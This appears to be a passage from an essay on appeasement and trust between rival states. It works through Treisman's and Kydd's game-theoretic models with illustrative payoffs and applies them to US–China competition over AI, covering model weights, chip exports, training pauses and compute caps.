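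Whatever its motive, a state benefits from delay only if it gains more from the extra time than its rival does. Britain gained on Germany in the air during 1939, but on land Germany gained tanks and factories and had fewer enemies to face, partly because of the concessions that were supposed to delay war. Delay is a much stronger policy when a state can get it by giving up something other than military power.

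Delay can also let a state learn more about a rival's aims. The political scientist Robert Powell (1996), whose model Treisman summarises, studied a declining state that, as in the 1930s, faces a challenger with unclear aims. The state should concede if those aims are limited, but fight as soon as possible if they are unlimited, because it will be weaker later. Not knowing which is the case, it weighs the advantage it loses by waiting against the chance of learning more.

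### When conceding to one challenger is rational

The state in Powell's model faces a single challenger, but Britain faced three. In December 1937 the Chiefs of Staff wrote that they could not foresee a time when British forces could protect the empire against Germany, Italy and Japan at once. Treisman's defence of appeasement starts from this kind of shortage.

Treisman is answering the familiar objection that a state which gives way to one challenger invites all the others. Economists made this objection precise with the example of a chain store that fights a price war against its first local competitor, even at a loss, so that competitors in other towns believe it enjoys fighting and stay away. In Treisman's model, a central state meets two challengers, one after the other. Each can submit, which is worth t to the state, or refuse. If a challenger refuses, the state can let the matter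 go and receive nothing, or fight, which lowers its payoff by k. Fighting secures t only if the state is strong. The challengers do not know whether it is, and assign a probability p that it is.

Treisman then adds that fighting uses up strength. A strong state that has already fought once obtains only t/a from a second fight, where a is greater than 1. Suppose t = 3, k = 2, p = 0.7 and a = 2. After one fight, a strong state would not fight again, because it would gain only 1.5, less than the 2 it would lose by fighting. The second challenger can work this out, so it refuses to submit. If the state had conceded to the first challenger, a strong state would still have its full strength and gain 3 − 2 = 1 by fighting the second. The second challenger would then expect to lose 0.7 × (3 + 2) = 3.5 by refusing and only 3 by submitting, so it would submit. The table gives the state's total payoff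 over both encounters.

| | Fighting uses up no strength | Fighting halves the gain from the next fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong state fights the first challenger** | 4 | 1 |
| **Strong state concedes to the first challenger** | 1 | 3 |
| **Weak state fights the first challenger** | 1 | −2 |
| **Weak state concedes to the first challenger** | 0 | 3 |

With unlimited strength, both kinds of state do better to fight, and the second challenger takes a concession as proof of weakness. With limited strength, both do better to concede, so a concession does not show which kind of state made it. In general, Treisman finds that conceding first can deter the second challenger when t lies between k and the smaller of 2ak and kp/(1 − p). Below that range even a strong state would not fight, and above it the prize is large enough that the second challenger will risk a challenge.

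This implies that reputation depends on circumstances. If even a resolute state would give way when fighting would bring heavy losses, observers who see it give way can infer little about what it would do when the losses would be small. Treisman's example is that conceding to a nuclear-armed North Korea would not show that the United States lacked the resolve to fight states without nuclear weapons.

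Treisman illustrates the argument with two empires. Between 1895 and 1902 Britain gave way to the United States over a Venezuelan boundary, a Central American canal and the Alaskan border, while the Boer War eventually absorbed 300,000 of its troops. The standard theory predicts that others would have tested Britain next. Instead, when British and French expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down. Spain under Philip IV fought for its reputation everywhere. Its Italian campaigns took money from its forces in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. By 1640 the monarchy could not deter a revolt in Catalonia. He offers these cases as illustrations, not tests, and two cases could not settle the matter.

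The model is a poor defence of Munich. Its challengers each move only once, and neither gains strength from the state's concession. Hitler made further demands, and what he received in 1938 and 1939 was largely military power. Treisman accepts that yielding is never rational if a challenger seeks to destroy its adversary in a single round. If the challenger's aims are unlimited but it asks for a limited amount each time, yielding may still help a state survive longer, provided the strength it saves deters another challenger. By that reasoning, Britain should have conceded to the lesser threats to deter the greatest one. Chamberlain proposed something close to this in 1934, but the Cabinet refused.

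### 1914 and 1938 as opposite lessons

People who fear that firmness will cause a war usually cite 1914. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne that June, Austria threatened Serbia, and Russia mobilised to protect Serbia. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so Germany declared war on both. German generals also expected Russia to be much stronger by about 1917 and preferred to fight sooner. On this reading, governments that mostly feared one another turned a regional quarrel into a world war, and slower, more reassuring moves might have prevented it.

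The lesson of 1914 is no more certain than the lesson of Munich. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had sought domination and accepted the risk of a general war, and historians still disagree about how far he was right. On one reading, Germany gambled because Britain had not said plainly that it would fight. If Fischer was right, the war usually given as the example of a spiral was partly the result of failed deterrence.

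Choosing between the two years does not help a government find out which kind of rival it faces, because each analogy, like the model it illustrates, starts from an assumption about the rival's intentions.

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use analogies to make decisions, not merely to justify them afterwards. From interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, he concludes that three analogies can account for America's choices in Vietnam: the Korean War, Munich, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. The military strategist Jeffrey Record calls the use of Munich in 1965 the worst misuse of the analogy, and finds considerable misuse wherever the United States could have chosen not to fight. North Vietnam was not Nazi Germany, and the United States could lose South Vietnam without losing its own security. Record notes in *Appeasement reconsidered*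 that supporters of the second war with Iraq cited Munich before it began, while opponents cited Vietnam.

Living through appeasement does not prevent a leader from misapplying its lessons. Anthony Eden, who had resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 in a dispute over appeasing Italy, was prime minister in 1956 when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, took over the Suez Canal. Eden saw Nasser as another dictator who had to be stopped, joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt, and withdrew under American pressure. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* describes his case as rare because few people who invoke Munich know it in any detail. It also cites a study in which appealing to historical analogy moved public support for a foreign policy by about 7 percent. An analogy can therefore be politically useful to a leader even if it does not fit.

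### What made these concessions dangerous

The concessions of 1938 were dangerous for three reasons that had little to do with Chamberlain's character. They shifted power to Germany, which gained a defensible border and then the weapons behind it. They could not be reversed without a war once German troops held the fortifications. And they were not conditional on anything that Britain could check. In return Hitler signed a paper, quoted in *What's the context?*, in which he and Chamberlain resolved to "continue our efforts to remove possible sources of difference".

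The Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 was less dangerous because it set a numerical limit, German yards needed years to reach that limit, and Britain could respond by building more ships. It was still hard to verify. Germany declared its battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it displaced about 42,000.

In AI, giving a rival the trained weights of a leading model would have all three features. The weights are a finished capability, the rival can copy them without limit, and nobody could control how it used them afterwards. Publishing the weights has the same effect on a rival, even if the developer never intended a concession.

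Selling advanced chips also shifts power, but the shift is easier to limit. The seller can stop further shipments, withhold software and repairs, and ask for inspections of where the chips are. It cannot recall chips already delivered, but those lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. A sale with no such conditions is much closer to the Munich pattern than a small sale that would end if the buyer cheated.

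The closest parallel is a territorial concession. If Washington stopped protecting Taiwan in exchange for promises of restraint elsewhere, Beijing could gain a strong military position and many of the world's most advanced chip factories at once. Germany made similar gains in Czechoslovakia in two steps, first the border and then the arms works. The parallel is imperfect because the chip factories depend on foreign equipment and skilled engineers and might not keep running after a seizure.

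A pause in training is a different kind of concession. It gives the rival time but no weapons or knowledge, and the state that paused can start again, though it cannot recover the lost months. Hotlines and shared research on preventing accidents give the rival even less. Someone who calls a pause "another Munich" must therefore show that the lost months would be decisive. If a few months' lead would let a rival subdue everyone else, a pause would have the same fatal flaw as ceding the Sudetenland, and Treisman's rule against yielding to a rival that can win in a single round would apply.

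## How much trust is needed, and how a first step can build it

Even a concession that gives a rival only time, such as a pause in training, is risky, because the rival may use that time to gain an advantage. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how much a state must trust its rival to take such a risk, and how it can build that trust. He published his first model in 1997. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, then asked when states can use costly signals to reassure each other. A costly signal is an act that a greedy state would be less willing to perform than a security-seeking one, so it gives evidence of a state's intentions. Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) brought the models together. In all of them, trust is the probability t that a state assigns to its rival being security-seeking.

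### The trust threshold

Two states choose once, at the same moment, whether to hold back or race. A greedy rival will race, and a security-seeking rival is expected to hold back. A security-seeking state that holds back then gets R with probability t and S with probability 1 − t. If it races, it gets T with probability t and P with probability 1 − t. Holding back is at least as good when

tR + (1 − t)S ≥ tT + (1 − t)P

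Collecting terms gives t(R − T) ≥ (1 − t)(P − S), and therefore

t ≥ (P − S) / (R − T + P − S)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability that the rival is security-seeking at which holding back is worth the risk. It depends on how much the state loses from each of the two mistakes described earlier. The state loses P − S by trusting a greedy rival and R − T by racing against a security-seeking one. If the first loss is ten times the second, the state needs odds of at least ten to one that its rival is security-seeking to justify holding back.

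The numbers below and in the examples that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured these payoffs for a real pair of states.

| What the state fears | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest losses | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Exploitation | 3 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 10/11 |
| Exploitation and a mutual race | 3 | 2 | −8 | −9 | 1/2 |
| Any racing, including its own | 3 | −7 | −8 | −9 | 1/11 |

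In the second row, being exploited would be a disaster, as it might be if a lead in AI became decisive, and the state must be about 91% sure its rival can be trusted before it holds back. In the third row, a mutual race is nearly as bad as being exploited, so the state loses little by wrongly trusting its rival, and the threshold drops back to one half. The last row subtracts 9 from every outcome in which anybody races, which is how the shared cost works in Abraham and colleagues' game. Exploiting the rival is then a disaster too, so a state would hold back even if it thought its rival ten times more likely to be greedy than not.

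Two officials in Washington could therefore agree that there is a 70% chance that Beijing is security-seeking and still disagree about policy. The one who mainly fears falling behind would race, while the one who mainly fears an uncontrolled race would hold back. More intelligence about Beijing's intentions would settle their disagreement only if it changed their estimate a lot.

### Why one side's trust is not enough

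A state that trusts its rival enough to pass its own threshold may still have to race. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey of these models, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) derive the same threshold and stress that peace needs trust on both sides. If Beijing is certain that Washington is security-seeking, but Washington thinks Beijing is probably greedy, Washington will race. Beijing can foresee this, so it races too.

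Even if both states pass the threshold, racing remains a stable outcome, as in any Stag Hunt. Each state's choice depends on the chance that its rival will hold back, which is lower than t if a security-seeking rival might race out of fear. If t is 80% but a security-seeking rival would hold back only 60% of the time, the chance of restraint is 48%, just below the 50% required in the first row.

A state needs less trust to choose restraint if it moves first and its rival can see the move. It can't gain by racing, because the rival will race in reply, so it compares tR + (1 − t)S with P, and its threshold becomes (P − S)/(R − S). The threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3 with the payoffs in the first row, and from 10/11 to 5/6 with those in the second. This gives a government some reason to announce a step of restraint and let its rival respond, instead of waiting for both to act together.

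The advantage disappears if the rival often misreads the move. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version, the second state sometimes mistakes restraint for racing and races in reply. With the first row's payoffs, the threshold rises back to one half once this happens a third of the time.

### How many rivalries are misunderstandings?

Mistrust can thus set two security-seeking states against each other. Kydd called such cases tragic spirals. In his model, each state receives an imperfect report about its rival's type, much like an intelligence estimate, before it chooses. He concluded in the 1997 article and the book that tragic spirals would make up a small share of the conflicts we observe, and that this share would shrink as information improves.

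This example uses the first row's payoffs and assumes that six in ten states are security-seeking and that reports are right 80% of the time. A state that receives a bad report about its rival lowers its trust from 60% to 27% and races. A state that receives a good report raises its trust to 86% and holds back. Both members of a pair are security-seeking 36% of the time, and in 36% of those pairs at least one state receives a false report, so tragic cases make up about 13% of all pairs. Pairs with at least one greedy member make up 64%, so about one conflict in six is tragic. If reports are right 95% of the time, the share falls to about one in twenty.

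A false report is less likely to set off a tragic spiral when few states are greedy. If nine in ten states were security-seeking, a state that received a bad report would still have 69% trust in its rival and would hold back.

If Kydd is right, a rival that keeps racing is usually greedy, which makes it harder to explain most rivalries by the spiral model. But his conclusion depends on each pair of states meeting only once, and it is considerably weaker when they meet repeatedly and misread each other.

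### Splitting the stakes

With trust at 1/4 and the first row's payoffs, a single round ends in a race. Kydd's remedy is for the states to play for part of the stakes first. In the version used here, a share a of the stakes is at issue in the first round and the remaining 1 − a in the second. Both states see what happened in the first round before they choose again.

Ideally, security-seeking states hold back in the first round, and hold back in the second only if their rival did so in the first, while greedy states race in both. This pattern lasts only if neither type would gain by departing from it.

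Take the security-seeking state first, with R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. If it holds back and its rival is also security-seeking, it gets 3 over the whole game. If its rival is greedy, it gets 0 in the first round and races in the second, for a total of 1 − a. If it races at the start, a security-seeking rival will take it for greedy and race in the second round, so it gets 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a. Against a greedy rival it gets 1. It dares the first step when

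3t + (1 − t)(1 − a) ≥ t(1 + a) + (1 − t)

which simplifies to

a ≤ 2t

The greedy state has T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. It can copy the step and then cheat when more is at stake. Against a security-seeking rival this earns 3a + 4(1 − a) = 4 − a, and against a greedy one it earns 1 − a. Racing from the start earns 4a + (1 − a) = 1 + 3a against a security-seeking rival and 1 against a greedy one. The greedy state declines to copy when

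t(1 + 3a) + (1 − t) ≥ t(4 − a) + (1 − t)(1 − a)

which simplifies to

a ≥ 3t / (1 + 3t)

With t = 1/4, the step must be worth at least 3/7 and at most 1/2 of the stakes. The next table shows the check for a step worth 45%.

| | Rival security-seeking (25%) | Rival greedy (75%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking state holds back first** | 3 | 0.55 | 1.16 |
| **Security-seeking state races first** | 1.45 | 1 | 1.11 |
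| **Greedy state copies, then cheats** | 3.55 | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| **Greedy state races first** | 2.35 | 1 | 1.34 |

Each type does slightly better by following the pattern, so a rival that holds back in the first round must be security-seeking. If the step were only 30% of the stakes, the greedy state would get 1.45 by holding back and 1.23 by racing, so holding back would not reveal a rival's type. If the step were 60%, the security-seeking state would get 1.05 by holding back and 1.15 by racing, so neither type would hold back.

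Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the first step as having an option value. A state that takes it can lose at most the first share of the stakes, and it learns whether to risk the rest. A state that races at the start never learns this, and its rival draws the wrong conclusion about its intentions.

A greedy state that copies this step passes up an immediate chance to exploit its rival, and risks being exploited itself if the rival is also greedy. It will copy the step only if the later gain is big enough to justify this, so the first step must be large enough to make copying unattractive.

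### How little trust is too little

The two limits move with t, and they don't move at the same rate.

| Trust (t) | Smallest step a greedy state won't copy | Largest step a security-seeking state dares |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 27% | 25% |
| 1/6 | 33% | 33% |
| 1/4 | 43% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 67% |
| 1/2 | 60% | 100% |

A suitable step exists when 3t/(1 + 3t) is no larger than 2t, that is, when t is at least 1/6. Below that, any step small enough for a frightened state to take is also small enough for a greedy one to fake. Splitting the stakes still lowers the trust required from 1/2 to 1/6.

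The table also shows that a more trusting state should ask for a larger first step. Where trust is common, a greedy state is more likely to find someone to exploit later, so it will give up more now to look harmless.

If exploitation is a disaster, the method helps much less. With S = −9 for both types, the security-seeking state dares a step of up to 2t/(10 − 9t), and the greedy state declines to copy a step of at least 3t/(10 − 6t). The first limit reaches the second only when

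3(10 − 9t) ≤ 2(10 − 6t)

or t ≥ 2/3. At t = 3/4 the step must lie between 41% and 46% of the stakes. A single round required 10/11, so the first step still helps, but a state that thinks its rival as likely greedy as not can't use it. If a mutual race is also a disaster (P = −8 for both types), the minimum falls to 1/24.

### When restraint reveals nothing

In game theory, an outcome is separating if the two types act differently, so that the act reveals the type, and pooling if both act alike. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes when each occurs in Kydd's game.

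Both types of state hold back in the first round, or pool on restraint, when trust is fairly high and the first round matters little. If t is 60% and the first step is 10% of the stakes, both hold back, because a greedy state can expect 2.8 from copying the step and only 1.3 from racing at once. A security-seeking state therefore learns nothing from the first round. Its trust is still 60%, above the threshold, so it holds back again, and there is a 40% chance that its rival cheats. This is why years of good behaviour on minor matters are poor evidence of how a rival will behave on major ones.

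The opposite case, pooling on racing, occurs when trust is low and the first step is too large for any state to risk. Between these two cases, when trust is low but the first step is small, greedy states copy the step only some of the time, so restraint is partial evidence that a state is not greedy. If a greedy state copied the step one time in three, seeing restraint would raise trust from 1/4 to 1/2.

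Offensive realists, who doubt that states can learn each other's intentions, have used these cases to argue that reassurance is hopeless. Yoder and Haynes call the argument a "Goldilocks problem". When states feel insecure, a cooperative gesture is too dangerous even for the well-meaning, and when they feel safe, it carries so little risk that any state can make it, whatever its intentions. Kydd replies that the stakes of the first round can be set between these extremes. Yoder and Haynes quote his book's claim that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

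That claim holds for the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use, but not for the ones above. In their version, the security-seeking state gets 2 from mutual restraint, the greedy state gets 2 from exploiting its rival, and both get 0 from a mutual race and −1 from being exploited. A security-seeking state will then take a first step of up to 2t, and a greedy state will not copy a step of 2t/(1 + 2t) or more. The second number is always smaller, so a suitable step exists at any level of trust above zero. In the earlier example, the greedy state could hope for 4 and the security-seeking state for only 3, with the same loss if the gamble failed, so at very low trust the greedy state was willing to risk more.

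Kydd states the condition more carefully in his 2000 article, where he argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who reassured the United States at the end of the Cold War with costly steps such as withdrawing troops from Afghanistan.

Even when a suitable step exists in theory, a government might not find it. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs and trust at 1%, the step must be worth between 1.96% and 2% of the stakes. No government could measure the value of a pause or a cap on compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) that precisely.

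### Two fixed types

The models sort states into two types and keep them there. Both simplifications make reassurance look easier than it is.

The greedier a state is, the larger the step it will copy. With t = 1/5 and the payoffs of the first example, the security-seeking state will risk a step of at most 2/5. A greedy state declines to copy that step only if its payoff from exploitation (T) is 5 or less. A government that designed its step to expose a moderately ambitious rival would be fooled by a very ambitious one.

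A rival's type can also change between rounds. In the separating outcome, the first step fully reveals the rival's type at the time, but as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors. If S = −9 in the second round, the state needs trust of at least 10/11 to hold back. It will therefore race if there is more than a one in eleven chance that the rival's leadership will turn greedy before then, even if the first step was completely convincing. This matters more the longer a state waits between a small step and a large one.

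Real leaders also don't calculate as the models require. In his 2015 textbook *International Relations Theory*, Kydd calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though he thinks it may be close enough in some contexts. Yoder and Haynes found that players in a laboratory cooperated less often than the model predicts.

### Known payoffs

In Kydd's game each state is unsure of its rival's type, but both know what every outcome is worth to each type. A small error about those values can make a first step fail. If S in the first example is −1 instead of 0, the minimum trust for a suitable step rises from 1/6 to 2/7. A state with t = 1/4 that believed S was 0 might offer a step of 45% of the stakes, when no step of any size would work.

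The states must also be able to divide the stakes into smaller parts, as they can by cutting missiles or troops in stages. Some of AI competition can be divided this way too, for example with successive caps on training runs. But if a single breakthrough would settle the contest, almost everything is at stake in the last round, and a greedy state loses little by faking restraint in the earlier ones.

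The problem is harder when the two governments judge the payoffs separately. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) drops the assumption that states know which game they are playing. If attack has the advantage, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if defence does, it is a Stag Hunt. Each state estimates the balance between attack and defence for itself, with a tiny error.

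In their model, this tiny doubt prevents all cooperation if the trust threshold is above one half. A state whose reading clearly favours attack will race. A state with a slightly better reading knows there is an even chance that its rival's reading is lower than its own, in which case the rival will race. The chance of restraint is therefore at most one half, which is below the state's threshold, so it races too. The same reasoning then applies to each slightly better reading in turn, without end. Two states can therefore race even when each is certain that they are in a Stag Hunt and that the other knows it.

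No government reasons through an endless chain of this kind. Acharya and Ramsay offer it as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them. They don't think the result vindicates offensive realism in general, because it fits the uncertainty about military technology before 1914 better than Germany's ambitions in the 1930s. When the threshold is below one half, the chain can break. In one of their examples, the threshold is 1/3 and states with favourable enough readings hold back.

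This result is another reason the payoffs matter for AI. With S = −9 and the other payoffs as in the first row, the threshold is 10/11 and the chain runs. The chain would not run if both governments also dreaded their own racing, as in the last row.

Talking does not repair the damage in the cases Acharya and Ramsay could solve. They model diplomacy as cheap talk, meaning statements that a state can make equally easily whatever its intentions, without giving anything up. A state gains if its rival holds back, even if it plans to race itself, so a state that is about to race also has reason to send a reassuring message. Baliga and Sjöström had earlier found that talk could help when each side was unsure only of the other's private costs of arming. Acharya and Ramsay leave costly signals out of their model but suspect that these would often work.

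### Visible moves

A first step can build trust only if the rival interprets it correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how much damage one misreading can do when security-seeking states interact repeatedly. In their model, the two states take turns moving first, and each cares only about the current round.

Suppose the payoffs are those in the first row, both states are security-seeking, each trusts the other at 80%, and each mistakes restraint for racing 5% of the time. The state that moves first needs 35% trust to hold back, so it does. If its rival misreads this as racing, the rival's trust falls from 80% to 17%, and it races. The first state doesn't know that its restraint was misread. When it sees its rival racing, it allows for the possibility of a mistake, but its trust still falls to 28%, and it races on its next turn. Both then race in every round, although both would have preferred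 peace and neither reasoned incorrectly.

Fewer misreadings can make the trap worse, because a state that sees its rival racing then has little reason to suspect a mistake. If states misread restraint 10% of the time, the first state in the example blames a mistake more readily. Its trust falls only to 43%, still above the 37% it needs, so it holds back again on its next turn. This undermines Kydd's conclusion that better information makes tragic spirals a smaller share of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept his conclusion for a single encounter. But in a version of their model where states remember only the latest move, the share of time that two security-seeking states spend in conflict does not shrink to zero even as misreadings become extremely rare.

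The trap depends on the first state not knowing how its rival interpreted its move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two security-seeking states eventually settle into peace if both can see when a misreading has occurred. The first state understands why its rival is racing, so it keeps holding back until the rival reads it correctly. A government that restrains its AI development therefore needs to make that step visible and find out how its rival has interpreted it.

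## Can reassuring signals be read correctly

A rival that sees a government hold back may still draw the wrong conclusion. Offensive realists doubt that a rival could ever learn enough from such a step to relax. John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the best-known statement of this view, argues that states can never be certain of one another's intentions and so must prepare for the worst.

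### The case against knowing a rival's intentions

Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, examined the evidence a state might use to judge a rival's intentions and found none of it reliable. He defines intentions as plans to threaten or use force. Only a few people in any government know those plans, and they can lie about them.

The Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Rosato's own summary of the argument, argues that indirect evidence reveals little about a state's intentions. Knowing a state's goals doesn't help much, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Shared ideology doesn't help either. Germany fought four other great powers in the First World War, and Rosato counts all five as liberal. Great powers seldom make deep arms cuts, because these would leave them exposed and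 make them look weak. A state's past conduct is a guide only if the same leader still faces the same circumstances. Peaceful states also have a reason to look aggressive, because it deters attackers. Even a correct reading of a rival's plans today is little guide to its plans under a new leader.

*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2016) was a response to Rosato in the same journal. As Yoder and Haynes describe the optimists' general case, a very uncertain state may run less risk by gambling on cooperation than by adopting policies that guarantee a spiral of hostility with a rival that might be harmless. If a government's trust threshold is one half, it can cooperate when it is 60% confident that the rival is harmless, well short of what Rosato would call a confident conclusion.

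Rosato's doubts are more persuasive when exploitation would be a disaster and the threshold is close to 10/11, because evidence about intentions is rarely strong enough to meet it. His point about future leaders, which Jervis also made, is hard to answer too, because watching a rival for changes protects a state only if it has time to react.

### A laboratory test of Kydd's model

Yoder and Haynes think offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states, because a rational state would not ignore a signal that greedy states rarely send. But the theory might still describe how people behave. To test this, they had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for money at Purdue University, in 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each.

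In each game, a computer paired two players at random and assigned each a type, security-seeking or greedy. Players knew their own type but not their partner's, only the probability that their partner was security-seeking (one third, one half or two thirds). They chose whether to cooperate (hold back) or defect (race). The payoffs in the second round were as follows.

| Player's type | R | T | P | S |
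|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking** | $1.00 | $0.67 | $0.33 | $0 |
| **Greedy** | $0.67 | $1.00 | $0.33 | $0 |

The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Between rounds, players saw their partner's move, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how sure they were.

Three levels of trust and six sizes of first step gave 18 combinations. According to the model, security-seeking players should cooperate in the first round in 17 of them. In 14 of the 18, two security-seeking players should always cooperate in the second round.

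The players responded to the size of the first step much as Kydd predicted. Pairs of security-seeking players cooperated in the second round most often when the first step was medium-sized. Cooperation was also stronger evidence that a player was security-seeking when the first step was larger. Security-seeking players made up about half of all players, but just under 60% of those who cooperated when the first step was smallest and nearly 85% when it was largest.

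The amount of cooperation was much lower than predicted.

| Second-round cooperation between two security-seeking players | Model | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust of 2/3, best first step** | 100% | 54% |
| **Trust of 1/3, first step worth 0.8 or 1** | 100% | 20–40% |

Many players were too pessimistic. Security-seeking players defected 43% of the time when cooperating in the first round was the better choice, given how other players actually behaved. With trust at two thirds and a first step worth 0.6, cooperating earned an average of $0.91 and defecting $0.65. Players who defected in such situations guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated, and their trust rose less when they saw a partner cooperate.

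Yoder and Haynes designed an easy test. After preliminary trials at a trust level of one third produced little cooperation, they added two higher levels. Low trust still reduced cooperation more than Kydd's claim about mistrustful states would suggest. They conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people and that the international system does not force it on everyone.

They acknowledge that officials may play more rationally than students, in which case the model would predict governments' behaviour better than it predicted the players'. The experiment also shows little about leaders who fear subjugation, because a player whose partner exploited them in the second round lost only 33 cents compared with defecting. Such leaders might be more cautious than the students. They would also have intelligence agencies and years of dealings with the rival, while the players had only a probability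 and a single move.

### Friendly signals count for less than hostile ones

Surveys also find that people interpret signals through what they already believe. In a survey experiment on how people judge other states' intentions, Albuyeh and Paradis (2018, *Thawing Rivalries and Fading Friendships*) found that respondents' political beliefs mattered more than what the other state did. Hostile signals were more effective than friendly ones, and making a signal costlier brought diminishing returns.

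*Bad World*, by Johnson and Tierney (2019), attributes this kind of asymmetry to a "negativity bias", the tendency of bad news to influence judgment more than good news does. They argue that it leads governments to exaggerate threats, gamble to avoid losses and remember failures better than successes.

Suppose security-seeking states take a certain step three times as often as greedy ones. A government that thinks its rival is 50% likely to be security-seeking should raise that estimate to 75% after seeing the step. If it gives friendly evidence only half its proper weight, it will raise the estimate to only 63%. To reach 75%, it would have to see a step that security-seeking states take nine times as often as greedy ones, which would probably expose the sender to much greater risk.

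In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) found that the bias also depends on who is judging. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals pushed opinion further apart. If Americans reacted the same way to Chinese restraint in AI, that restraint would mainly persuade those who already favoured an agreement. Beijing would then have reason to doubt that the next administration would see its restraint the same way.

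The officials who make foreign policy also have biases. Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that they often depart from the view that states should judge intentions by military capabilities, including changes such as a unilateral arms cut. Leaders often ignore costly signals and rely on vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on counting weapons. A cap on compute might therefore impress the analysts who track data centres but make little difference to a president who had a bad meeting with the other side's leader.

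### Trust built at home

A state can also give evidence of its intentions by how it governs itself. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* reports that the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies are often more useful than arms cuts for building trust. A state that cuts its missiles is worse off if its rival doesn't, but most of what it gains or loses by freeing political prisoners is the same whatever its rival does. McManus and her coauthors call this independence.

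Suppose a share β of a policy's payoff depends only on the state's own choice, and the rest depends on how the rival responds. A security-seeking state that is certain of being exploited will still choose the cooperative policy if

βR + (1 − β)S > βT + (1 − β)P

which means

β > (P − S) / (R − T + P − S)

This is the same formula as the trust threshold, with independence in place of trust. With the modest losses used earlier, a state with no trust will take the step if more than half of its payoff is independent. If exploitation would be a disaster (S = −9), more than ten-elevenths of it must be independent.

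Above this threshold, a security-seeking state can risk a first step of any size, so a government doesn't have to calibrate that step as finely as Kydd's method requires. A greedy state also can no longer claim that it failed to act only because it feared being cheated.

The main example is the Soviet Union under Gorbachev. In 1986 he released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 that year to 80,000 in 1988. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, wrote that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's strongest sceptics. Kydd treats the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as the first important costly signal, but McManus and her coauthors think these reforms had already prepared the way for it.

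Illiberal policies can also reassure. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, American officials suspected him of communist sympathies and withheld support. His crackdown on communists reassured the officials, and he visited the White House later that year.

Domestic policy is evidence of a state's intentions abroad only if the two are linked, and the link is often weak. Rosato would say that a state's domestic character reveals little about its plans. According to the publisher's summary of a later book by Rosato, Moscow and Washington still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage at the end of the Cold War. This is partly compatible with the view that trust grew, because trust can rise enough for a treaty without becoming complete. The effect of Gorbachev's domestic reforms is also hard to separate from that of his concessions abroad.

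AI policies that have the least effect on a state's position against its rival also tend to reveal the least about its intentions. A law against AI-generated sexual images doesn't weaken a state against its rival, but a greedy state could pass it just as easily. Strict safety tests for the most advanced models would reveal more about how a government weighs safety against speed, but they could slow its laboratories and give the rival a lead. Limits on the use of AI by a state's own security services might be a better signal, since they would deny an ambitious government a tool it probably wants.

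### Telling defensive from offensive forces

States can signal their intentions through their military forces if defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Jervis (1978) considered whether they differ in this way together with whether attack or defence has the advantage.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Most dangerous: a state must threaten others to be safe | A security dilemma, but each state may still be able to protect itself |
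| **Forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

How a state uses a force matters as much as its design. Jervis's example is Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive but protected the Egyptian army when it attacked Israel in 1973. Rosato adds that delegates to the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and that great powers have too many missions to buy only defensive forces just to send a signal.

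Glaser is more hopeful about cases where offensive and defensive forces differ. A security-seeking state can then choose defence and lose little, while a greedy state that did the same would give up its means of expansion.

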